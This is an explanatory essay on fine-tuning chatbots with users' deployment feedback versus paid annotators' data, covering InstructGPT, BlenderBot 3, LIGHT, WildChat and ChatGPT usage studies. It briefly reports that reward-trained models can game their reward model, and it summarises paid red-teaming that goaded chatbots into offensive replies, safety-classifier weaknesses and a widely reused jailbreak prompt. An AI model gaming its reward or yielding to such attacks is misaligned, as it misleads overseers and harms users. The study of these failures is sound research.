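# Learning from users after deployment: real-world feedback and annotator-built datasets

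## Two sources of training data and the argument for learning from users

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue a document, which is different from answering a question or holding a conversation. Developers then fine-tune the model for those tasks by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Much of the difference between a pre-trained model and a usable chatbot comes from these examples, so it matters who supplies them.

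Training data can come from two groups of people, annotators and users. Annotators are people whom a company or research group pays to write conversations or judge answers for a dataset. A crowdworker is an annotator hired through an online marketplace. Users are people who use a released system for their own purposes, and some papers call them "organic users". Deployment data are the conversations and reactions that developers record during this use. Meta made an unusually open case for deployment data in August 2022, when it put a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website and announced that conversations with the public would make it better and safer.

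### How human feedback trains a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pre-trained model, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. In the first of three steps, annotators wrote good answers to prompts (the text a person types into the model), and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

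The second step produced a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The fine-tuned model wrote between four and nine answers to a prompt, and an annotator ranked them. The researchers then trained the reward model to give each answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y), such that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a person would choose:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

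Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and when the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Ranking is an efficient way to collect such comparisons, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

In the third step, the model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers without human input, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way can find answers that score well without being good, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model moved away from its state after the first step. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside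 a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Rankings by annotators are only one form of human feedback. Users can give explicit feedback, which is a deliberate judgment such as a thumbs-up or a complaint. They also unintentionally give implicit feedback when they rephrase a question, correct the answer or say thanks. A developer can infer from these reactions whether the answer satisfied them.

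Developers also differ in when they collect training data. A research group can gather its judgments once, before release, and freeze the dataset. A company with a running product can instead repeatedly release a model, record what people do with it, and retrain. This supplies examples without a payment for each one, and each new batch concerns the failures of a recent version. However, researchers no longer choose the topics, and people can deliberately give misleading feedback. The pace of retraining varies widely. Meta planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large successive batches, whereas some commercial products now retrain on user data within hours.

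### Who writes the inputs and who judges the outputs

"Trained on user data" can mean that users wrote the prompts or that they judged the answers, and InstructGPT's customers did only the first. Of the 33,207 prompts that trained its reward model, 26,584 (80 percent) came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a test interface that carried a notice about reuse. Annotators wrote the rest. All 31,144 training prompts in the reinforcement learning step came from customers. About 40 contractors ranked the answers under the researchers' instructions, and customers had no say in the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to infer what the customer wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear. They acknowledge that a contractor's reading could differ from the customer's intention, since the contractor saw only the text and not the setting in which someone would use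 the answer.

In the set of written answers for the first step, by contrast, annotators wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts. Their share is this large partly because the researchers often made several examples out of one instruction. The more basic reason is that a developer can't learn from users until it has a model they will use, and people rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so there were few to collect.

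It is harder to find a case that reverses InstructGPT's arrangement, with annotators writing the inputs and users judging the outputs. The nearest public case is the first round of LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game. In that round, unpaid players talked to models trained only on crowdworkers' dialogues and judged them by continuing or leaving. The match is only partial, because the players also wrote the messages the models replied to.

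Examples of one group both talking to a chatbot and rating its replies are easier to find. For the Feedback on Interactive Talk & Search (FITS) dataset, Meta's researchers had crowdworkers talk with chatbots that could search the internet. The crowdworkers also marked replies as good or bad, identified the part of the system at fault, and suggested something better. On the BlenderBot 3 website, members of the public talked to the chatbot and rated its replies.

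| | Annotators judge the outputs | Users judge the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators write the inputs** | FITS: crowdworkers' conversations and ratings | LIGHT, first round (a loose fit): crowdworkers' dialogues as training data, players' decisions to carry on |
| **Users write the inputs** | InstructGPT's reward model: mostly customers' prompts, contractors' rankings | BlenderBot 3: the public's conversations and thumbs |

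### The self-feeding chatbot and LIGHT

BlenderBot 3 had forerunners at the same company, then called Facebook. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot". At every turn, it used the conversation, including its partner's latest message, to estimate how satisfied the partner was. If the estimate was above a threshold, the chatbot stored the partner's message as an example to imitate. If it was below, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and stored the answer as a second type of example. The researchers periodically retrained the chatbot on everything it had gathered.

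They measured how often the chatbot picked the true next line of a conversation out of 20 candidates. Trained on 20,000 ordinary examples, it scored 30.3 percent, and adding 60,000 examples of each self-gathered type raised this to 39.7. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the same addition raised the score only from 44.7 to 46.3. Training the chatbot to imitate its own lines lowered the score, from 30.3 to 22.7 even when the researchers kept only lines with a high estimated satisfaction. The people in the "deployment" were crowdworkers instructed to chat naturally, which limits what the experiment can show about users and places it with FITS in the grid.

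*Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019) introduced LIGHT, a research platform with a game world and about 11,000 episodes of character dialogue, all from crowdworkers. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a free public game that people played for fun. A player and a model each took a character and sent six messages, and then the player chose whether to go on to another episode. More than 13,000 people played. The researchers trained the first models on the crowdworkers' dialogues alone, added 50,982 examples from the game for the second, and added a further 180,010 for the third. They used only the players' lines as examples to imitate and discarded the models' lines.

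On game conversations reserved for testing, accuracy at picking the actual next line from 20 options rose from 81.6 percent to 84.6 and then 87.6. With equal amounts of training data, players' data gave 83.6 percent accuracy on a similar test, compared with 80.6 percent for crowdworkers' data. Players' data was also cheaper, since advertising the game cost about a fifth as much per message as paying crowdworkers. Adding game data had a smaller effect on the players themselves, raising the share who carried on by 1.3 percentage points (±0.7) from roughly 70 percent.

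LIGHT also gives a small example of why it matters who judges a model. The researchers deployed a small model and a larger one, and players, who were free to leave a dull conversation, left the larger one more often. Paid crowdworkers, who stay to the end, tested a matched pair of the two. They found fewer mistakes of most kinds in the larger model but found it repetitive or boring more than twice as often, and they gave the two almost identical overall scores (3.69 and 3.67).

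Imitating people's own lines works when both sides of a conversation do the same thing, as in a role-playing game, but in most products they don't. Someone who gives instructions to an assistant does not want instructions back, so the user's messages cannot serve as examples of good answers. The developer has to learn from the user's ratings of the model's answers instead, which is why BlenderBot 3 included feedback buttons.

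### The BlenderBot 3 deployment

BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and keep a memory of earlier conversation. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe building it by fine-tuning OPT-175B, a pre-trained model that Meta had already released, on public datasets and on FITS. When the chatbot launched publicly, its fine-tuning data therefore came from annotators, apart from some conversations from the LIGHT game.

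Meta opened the website to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Visitors first saw a page that described the research and asked them to agree to terms allowing Meta to release selected conversations for research after removing identifying details. A box on the chat page let them withhold a conversation. Visitors could rate each of the chatbot's messages with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a list of five reasons: off topic or ignoring me, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, looks like spam or advertising, and other. The chatbot then apologised with a stock phrase and might ask what it could have done better, which the visitor could answer in free text. A safety filter checked messages from both the visitor and the chatbot, and when it flagged one, the chatbot changed the subject.

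Four days after launch, an update to Meta AI's public announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reported 70,000 conversations and feedback from a quarter of participants. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what followed, including how the researchers used the data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. The shared data contained over 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. In the part they analysed, from launch to 17 November 2022, 31 percent of users gave some feedback, but about 95 percent of the chatbot's messages received no reaction. The researchers also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the same messages, with three workers judging each message and the majority deciding. The user's verdict on these messages can therefore be compared with the crowdworkers'.

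Much of the public evidence about learning from users comes from this one deployment because Meta released its users' conversations. Companies with far larger products seldom do this.

### The argument in six premises

The reasoning behind the project runs through several of Meta's texts and is easier to test when set out in order.

1. A model does best when its training data resembles the use that people will make of it.
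2. Annotators' data does not resemble that use.
3. Users' data does.
4. Users' reactions show which of the model's answers were good.
5. Developers can filter out careless feedback, which people give in haste or without attention, and adversarial feedback, which they give in order to mislead.
6. Training on the rest does not corrupt the signal: users' approval still picks out good answers after developers have trained the model to win approval.

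If all six hold, a model should improve when developers retrain it on its users' conversations and reactions, and it should keep improving as more people use it.

The first premise is that the best data for fine-tuning comes from the actual use of a system, or from close to it, which Xu and colleagues call intuitive. For the second, Meta AI wrote that studies with annotators "can't reflect the diversity of the real world". Shuster and colleagues explain in the BlenderBot 3 report that researchers' instructions largely decide what crowdworkers talk about, while what users want varies and changes. The third premise follows almost by definition in these texts, since deployment data consists of what people chose to type. The thumbs ratings and the list of reasons are based on the fourth. For the fifth, Meta's researchers developed methods that discard or discount suspicious feedback. Some of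 these methods judge a user by all of that person's conversations together. The sixth is mostly implicit. Meta AI expected the chatbot to become "better and safer" as more people talked to it, which requires that a thumbs-up keep the same meaning from one round of training to the next.

Cost is another reason to prefer users, because paid annotation does not grow as easily as a popular product does. This reason matters only if the cheaper data is also good, so it depends on the six premises and does not help establish them.

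Like the grid, the premises separate who writes the inputs (premises 1 to 3) from who judges the outputs (premises 4 to 6). A developer can accept the case for users' inputs but reject the case for users' judgments. This is roughly the approach of InstructGPT, which used customers' prompts but paid contractors to rank the answers. Meta's own researchers, Xu and colleagues, trained a reward model for BlenderBot 3x on both the public's reactions and crowdworkers' judgments of the same deployment.

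## How annotators' data differs from real use

The first two premises are that training data should resemble real use and that annotators' data does not. The data can differ from real use in four ways: the topics of the conversations, the people who hold them, the pay and instructions those people receive, and, in datasets meant to make chatbots safer, the attacks that annotators are paid to carry out. These differences need to be considered separately because a developer who wants to keep relying on annotators can fix only some of them.

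### Topics

Researchers shape the topics even when they try not to. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) describes FITS, the crowdworker dataset that helped to train BlenderBot 3. To find tasks that people would care about, the researchers asked 152 annotators what they would want from a hypothetical chatbot with internet access. This produced 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway or finding a child-friendly resort in the Bahamas. Crowdworkers then picked one of two randomly selected tasks and asked a chatbot for help with it. A worker who asked about gravel probably had no driveway to cover, and had to guess what someone with a driveway would ask next.

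The AI company Anthropic gave its workers more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers asked a model for help with any task they could carry out in text, and at each turn chose the better of two replies. Partway through, the researchers sent their regular workers a list of things to try, including rewriting a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper, getting the model to admit that it is an AI, and asking why machine screws matter when cooking pasta, to see whether the model would object. The researchers also discouraged repetition, which they suspect pushed experienced workers towards esoteric conversations. People who use an assistant at work, by contrast, may well make the same routine request every week.

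In the PRISM dataset, the type of conversation researchers requested had a significant effect on the topics participants raised, even though participants wrote every opening prompt themselves. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 crowdworkers, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any topic, two on something that reflected the person's values, and two on something that people in their community would disagree about. Characteristics such as age, gender and birthplace also had some significant effects on topic, although people of varied backgrounds contributed to every topic.

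### People

A large dataset can come from very few people. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that about 20 of them had produced about 80 percent of the data. They read these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose writing was the most sophisticated and varied. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not select anyone for the quality of their judgments. They later also hired through Upwork, a site for freelancers, but Mechanical Turk still supplied about 80 percent of the datasets.

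The researchers and the workers agreed on about 63 percent of roughly 320 pairs of replies, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This is poor support for the conjecture, though some of the disagreement may come from hard cases, since workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Of 28 regular workers surveyed, 23 were between 25 and 44 years old and none was 55 or older.

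The choice of annotators matters more when people differ in what they like. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to match each national population. Participants saw everyday prompts with four replies each. One was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had prepared the other three to express different values. Americans chose the default reply 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. Participants read the replies in their own languages, so the quality of the wording may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer who asked only Americans would overestimate how often people in the other four countries prefer the default reply.

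### Pay and instructions

Users generally want an answer, whereas annotators want to complete the task to the researcher's satisfaction. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that Mechanical Turk's payment by the task rewarded quicker conversations. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

Weak incentives can also affect annotators' judgments, separately from any preference they have for agreeable answers. Anthropic's detailed instructions warned workers that the model had no internet access and told them to be very suspicious of any web link. Workers still often preferred replies with links that did not work, whereas a person who needed the page would have clicked the link and found that it was broken.

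Instructions change behaviour more directly. Xu and colleagues told FITS crowdworkers to spread a request over several messages so that the exchange would feel like a conversation, whereas a user in a hurry might put everything in one. When the chatbot failed, the worker could supply a better answer, and the conversation continued as if the chatbot had given it. This was sensible, because a weak chatbot would otherwise get stuck and yield no further data. But it also removed the obvious option of leaving after a bad answer, which players of LIGHT had.

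Instructions can also make a dataset unusually polite. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic filter for offensive language over two collections of human messages. The filter flagged 16.5 percent of messages from Reddit and 3.9 percent of messages in ConvAI2, a dataset whose crowdworkers had instructions not to use toxic language. Reddit is a poor substitute for conversations with a chatbot, but people write there for their own reasons.

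### Attacks performed for pay

A chatbot that learns only from polite conversations has little preparation for hostile ones, so the same 2020 project paid crowdworkers to try to goad chatbots into saying something offensive. The crowdworkers marked each chatbot reply as safe or unsafe as they went, and three other annotators then checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset contains 5,784 conversations. About 40 percent of the messages are offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots.

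Xu and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how different factors changed the odds that an attack would draw an offensive reply. Workers often started by swearing, which existing filters catch easily, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive subjects. They estimated that the new instructions cut the odds that a worker's message was offensive by about 30 percent and raised the odds of an offensive reply by about 20 percent.

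Workers also got better at getting offensive replies with practice. The odds of such a reply rose by about 4 percent with each task a worker had completed, and by about 15 percent with each message within a conversation, as the worker found that chatbot's weaknesses. The workers also self-selected, in that those who went on to do many tasks were already more successful in their first task than those who stopped after one.

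The researchers welcomed these effects because skilled attackers produce useful data faster. But the effects also make the dataset less like what people do unprompted, which in this case was to swear. The labels differ from real use too, because paid attackers write hostile messages but label the replies cooperatively, whereas an adversarial user can also give malicious ratings. A developer who uses a dataset of paid attacks can therefore prepare a chatbot for hostile messages and still be unprepared for malicious ratings.

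A good argument for accepting some of this mismatch is that unsafe replies are rare in ordinary use, so a developer needs more examples of them than real use supplies. Crowdworkers who examined a sample of BlenderBot 3's messages to the public judged 1.1 percent of them inappropriate. At that rate, 10,000 labelled messages would contain about 110 examples. The paid attackers produced about 10,500 offensive replies in fewer than 6,000 conversations. The first premise, that the best data resembles real use, is therefore too simple for rare failures, but it is still unclear whether paid attacks supply the right kind of examples.

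### The BlenderBot 3x safety classifier

The filter on the BlenderBot 3 website was a safety classifier, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. In 2020, Xu and colleagues expected that a classifier trained on the attacks they had paid people to make would be the most likely to succeed in real use, because the attacks took place in conversations between people and chatbots. Older training data consisted of single messages that people had written. A classifier trained only on the older data scored between 80 and 91 on three older tests but 61 on the new attacks. Adding the attacks to its training data raised its score on them to about 81.

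These scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, usually multiplied by 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 80 unsafe messages and a classifier flags 50, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 80 percent, its recall is 50 percent and its F1 is about 62. When unsafe messages are a small minority, a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and one that flags only a single obvious insult has perfect precision but poor recall, so neither gets a high F1.

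BlenderBot 3's classifier was trained on the paid attacks, two other crowdworker datasets and a collection of Wikipedia comments. Xu and colleagues trained a new version for BlenderBot 3x on the same data plus messages from the deployment that annotators had labelled. They tested both versions on data from every source.

| Test data | BlenderBot 3 classifier (F1) | BlenderBot 3x classifier (F1) |
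|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 deployment | 51.42 | 98.44 |
| Paid attacks on chatbots | 80.48 | 80.49 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.96 | 84.36 |
| Crowdworkers' messages written to fool a classifier | 86.21 | 78.71 |
| Crowdworkers' ordinary offensive messages | 93.64 | 93.84 |

Xu and colleagues conclude, roughly, that the old classifier had learned to handle crowdworkers but failed with the public. They also report a problem with the comparison. The old classifier had already screened the conversations on the website and kept out any unsafe reply it caught, so the unsafe replies that remained were the ones it had missed.

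If the chatbot drafted 100 unsafe replies and the classifier stopped 80, its recall would be 80 percent. But the conversation record would contain only the 20 it missed, so testing the classifier on that record would give a recall of zero. The measured score of 51 is well above what this extreme case would give, but it is biased downward in the same way. The 47-point gap therefore overstates the difference between annotators and users, though these figures don't show by how much. A fairer test would score both classifiers on replies collected before any filtering.

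The new classifier also had the advantage that its extra training data came from the same deployment as the test, so some of the improvement may reflect how annotators labelled those messages. Its score on messages written to fool a classifier fell by 7.5 points. The result supports the use of users' inputs, but it provides no evidence about users' judgments because annotators supplied the labels.

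Two other comparisons avoid the screening problem. In LIGHT, players' data gave an accuracy three points higher than the same amount of crowdworkers' data. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues tried adding more public dialogue datasets, including FITS and Anthropic's helpfulness data, to the training of a smaller version of the chatbot. Its replies to deployment conversations then scored 82.9 percent on a reward model, down from 83.3, whereas suitable use of the deployment data raised the score. The researchers suspect that the public datasets were too unlike the deployment. The chatbot may also have had little to gain from more annotators' data, having already been trained on a great deal of it. The LIGHT comparison is cleaner, and it suggests that matched data helps by a few points, much less than the classifier scores seem to suggest.

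### Correcting the mismatch with weights

If annotators neglect a topic, a developer can make the examples they did produce count for more. Let p_user(x) be the share of real use that consists of inputs of kind x, and p_annotator(x) their share of the dataset. The developer gives each example the weight

w(x) = p_user(x) / p_annotator(x)

Statisticians call this importance weighting. It works because an input's share of the dataset multiplied by its weight equals its share of real use. If L(x) is the model's average error on inputs of kind x, then

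Σ p_annotator(x) × w(x) × L(x) = Σ p_user(x) × L(x)

Training to reduce the weighted error on the left therefore reduces the error that users would meet, which is on the right.

Take a dataset of 10,000 examples in which a topic, say tax questions, makes up 1 percent of the data but 10 percent of real use. The 100 tax examples each get a weight of 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. The other 9,900 get 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. The weighted dataset now has the right proportions, but it depends heavily on 100 examples, and any oddity in them counts ten times over. A standard formula expresses this loss as an effective sample size:

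n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (100 × 10² + 9,900 × 0.909²) ≈ 5,500

An average over the weighted dataset is about as reliable as one over 5,500 examples taken directly from real use, provided that errors vary by a similar amount within each topic. This effective sample size shrinks quickly as the topic becomes rarer in the dataset. With only 10 tax examples, each would need a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would fall to about 925.

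If annotators never asked about tax, p_annotator(x) is zero for tax questions and the weight is undefined. The left-hand sum has no term for these questions, so however the developer reweights the other examples, the training data still has none from a tenth of the model's real use. The model may answer tax questions well by generalising from other topics, but the weighting doesn't contribute to that.

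The method also requires p_user(x), which a developer can measure only by observing real use of a working product. Topic counts are enough for this, so the developer doesn't need conversations to train on. The weights correct only how often each kind of input appears. The method assumes that annotators and users who typed the same question would want the same answer, so it can't correct for differences in judgment between a hurried annotator and a user who needed the information.

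### Recruiting a wider range of annotators

Broader recruitment might reduce these differences, since most of the examples above come from small or narrow groups of annotators. PRISM was an early large-scale attempt at this. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, to recruit people born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour. They included samples matched to the British and US censuses on age, gender and ethnicity. The dataset as a whole still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and all of its participants spoke English.

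Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Sixty-six percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Annotators responded to some prepared prompts and also wrote their own, which was meant to cover more real uses. After the first turn of a conversation, they wrote every message themselves.

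Even diverse annotators can choose only among the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues classified models' replies to everyday prompts by the values they expressed, such as religion and family ties ("traditional") or reason and individual choice ("secular-rational"). When a model wrote four replies independently, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional one, so a person who wanted such a reply usually had none to choose. Annotator-built datasets can therefore lack replies that users want, as well as questions that users ask.

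The researchers raised the figure from 15 to 60 percent by asking a single model to write four replies together and to make them represent diverse values. They then tested whether this change helped a model to learn. Another model acted as the judge, standing in for people with particular values and choosing the replies that fitted those values. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, barely moved the trained model towards those values. With the more varied replies, the judge preferred the trained model to the original in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The judge's preferences were the same in both conditions, so recruiting annotators more widely would not have produced this improvement.

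Recruitment mainly fixes one of the four differences, the difference in people, and even then it can easily target the wrong population. A census-matched sample resembles a country's population, which may differ considerably from a particular product's users. One in ten PRISM participants said that they were not familiar with language models at all. Adding countries may also increase variety less than recruiting broadly within one. In the five-country survey, people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, but the countries as a whole looked much alike on these everyday prompts.

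A wider group of annotators will bring some new topics, particularly when they write their own prompts, but they are still thinking of something to ask because a study has asked them to. Hourly pay removes a reason to rush, and Community Alignment's attention tests catch some inattentive workers, but neither gives annotators a personal need for the answer. Wider recruitment also doesn't change why people attack, since a more varied group of paid attackers still follows instructions and stops when the task ends. InstructGPT's use of customers' prompts addresses the lack of varied topics more directly. It keeps the paid judges, but it requires a product that people already use.

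## Which people and tasks user data covers

A deployed product supplies real requests, but only from its own users. The third premise, that users' data resembles real use, therefore depends on whose use the developer wants to serve. People appear in the data only if they choose to use the product, allow the developer to use their conversations, and react to the answers. If those who drop out at any of these stages differ from those who remain, the data will misrepresent the group the developer started with.

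BlenderBot 3's data went through all three selections. Only adults in the United States could use the website, and many early visitors presumably came to try a new chatbot, with no particular task in mind. The 353,000 released conversations, with about 6.2 million messages, came only from people who agreed to share them. Xu and colleagues analysed a subset of 227,637 conversations, of which 19 percent contained a reaction. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.3 percent of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2 percent. Training a model on the thumbs instead of the conversations narrows its sources from everyone who agreed to share to only the 31 percent who gave feedback.

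### LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat

Academic researchers have run free chat services to collect users' conversations. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations from a website that offered 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two of their choice, or compare two anonymous ones, and the team regularly published rankings to keep people interested. They report that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. That description can't be true of everyone, since nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, from the model family that the site offered by default.

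Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in exchange for transcripts of their conversations. The dataset has 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Free access gave people with practical tasks, such as writing an essay, a reason to take part. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, judge that WildChat reflects real needs more closely than LMSYS-Chat-1M does.

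Prompt lengths reflect this difference in purpose. WildChat's prompts average 296 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word), compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 19 in Anthropic's annotator-built dataset. Some of WildChat's higher average comes from a minority of very long prompts, but these also reflect purpose, since people who paste in a document usually want something done with it. WildChat's conversations are also slightly longer, averaging 2.5 exchanges compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

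The tasks differ too. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters and found that most of the questions concerned coding and software. They warn that two clusters contained many near-identical prompts, which scripts may have submitted in batches. Zhao and colleagues found that 62 percent of 1,000 sampled WildChat conversations asked for writing help or creative writing, and only 7 percent asked for code. They had worried that requests for code would dominate because they hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site popular with software developers.

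Liu and colleagues used a rubric to score the quality of prompts from both datasets, and WildChat's scored higher. Quality matters for feedback because people's reactions to a trivial prompt provide little information about the models that answer it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate prompts from 1 to 10 by how well they would test a model's problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. In visitors' votes between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5, GPT-4 won 52 percent of the time on 50 high-scoring prompts and 22 percent on 50 low-scoring ones.

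WildChat is broad as well. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small model on different datasets and measured how well each copy predicted the opening prompts in the other datasets. On two of these datasets, only the copy trained on that same dataset did better than the WildChat copy. Breadth is valuable because reweighting a dataset can't add topics it lacks. However, this test doesn't establish that WildChat has topics in the right proportions.

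The data may not represent chatbot users in general. People shared links to the service on Reddit, and nobody needed an account, which may have attracted users who wanted to say things they would avoid under their own names. An automatic filter flagged 6 percent of users' messages, about twice the rate in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and most of the flagged messages were sexual. A few people can also account for a lot of data. One jailbreak prompt, text meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

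Collecting data for longer doesn't necessarily solve this. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examines a later release, WildChat-4.8M, and reports huge spikes in conversations per day towards the end of the collection period. Much of this activity did not look like conversation, so the analysis uses only data from before September 2024.

### Comparison with commercial assistants

The best available comparison for these datasets is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own product. The study sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. By July 2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, around 10 percent of the world's adult population.

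| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Period** | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| **Why people came** | Mainly to try and compare models | Free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Their own purposes, at work or at home |
| **Account** | None needed | None needed | Logged-in consumer accounts only |
| **Writing** | One of several smaller topics | 62 percent | 36 percent in July 2024, 24 percent a year later |
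| **Programming** | Most questions | 7 percent | 4 percent |

The categories don't match exactly, so only the large differences mean much. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains far too much programming to represent ChatGPT's consumer users, and WildChat probably contains too much writing. The largest category on ChatGPT, at about 29 percent of messages, was practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and especially tutoring, itself a tenth of all messages. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they supplied. By mid-2025, another 7 percent of messages involved creating or analysing images and other media, which text-only datasets can't cover.

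The public datasets also come from an early period. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80 percent of active users whose names indicated a gender had typically masculine first names. By June 2025 the figure was 48 percent. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent in a year, mostly because existing users changed how they used ChatGPT. Even a perfectly representative sample of ChatGPT's users from 2023 would therefore not represent its current users well.

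Usage also differs between commercial products. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure of 4 percent for programming on ChatGPT with an Anthropic study in which about a third of work-related conversations with Claude concerned computing. They attribute the gap partly to differences between the two products' users and partly to Anthropic's decision to count only conversations that might involve an occupational task. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the methods of usage studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company sorted its conversations differently, so some of the apparent differences between products will come from the sorting. But if even part of the programming gap is real, a developer who trained on Claude's conversations would get a very different mix of tasks from one who trained on ChatGPT's.

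OpenAI's figures also leave out much use. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business, enterprise and education plans. They suggest that programming help fell as a share of ChatGPT messages because programmers had moved to tools outside the chat window. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated continuation that now runs to September 2026, still excludes enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data likely underrepresents business and technical use. Training a model only on consumer conversations would leave the same gap, which matters if the developer also sells the model to companies.

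An independent study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), draws on complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations, depending on the country, and coursework was about as common as work. The histories contain roughly 160 conversations per person, whereas WildChat has about five per internet address. Researchers can therefore use them to see how one person's requests change over months, but the sample includes only people willing to share their full history.

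### Consent and privacy

WildChat required visitors to accept a written agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their data. Anyone who declined could not use the chatbot. LMSYS-Chat-1M obtained consent through its website's terms of use. In both cases, a person with a confidential contract to summarise had good reason to go elsewhere. The datasets can't show how many people did so, because those who left produced no conversations.

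Commercial assistants usually let people use the product without sharing their messages for training. ChatGPT's consumer users could opt out in this way during the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied. The study excludes users who opted out, people who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, closed or banned accounts, and deleted conversations. If people are more likely to opt out or delete a conversation when the subject is private, then health, money and relationships will be underrepresented in the remaining data.

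The default setting also affects whose data is included, since many people never change it. An opt-out system includes everyone who takes no action, so its sample is larger than an opt-in system's and probably closer to the whole user base. But not opting out is weaker evidence of agreement than opting in, because some people won't have known they had a choice.

Removing personal details also changes the data. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole conversations that contained identifying information. This is likely to delete a disproportionate number of letters, CVs and emails, which tend to include names and addresses. Zhao and colleagues instead removed the details and kept the conversations, which preserves the mix of tasks but may make some requests harder to understand.

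Privacy rules also limit what anyone can check. Nobody on OpenAI's team read the messages in its study. A language model sorted them into categories, and the team tested the model's accuracy against human judgments on conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. The test is reasonable, but its result applies to the study only if the model is equally accurate on messages from ChatGPT's much larger and more varied population.

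### Who reacts

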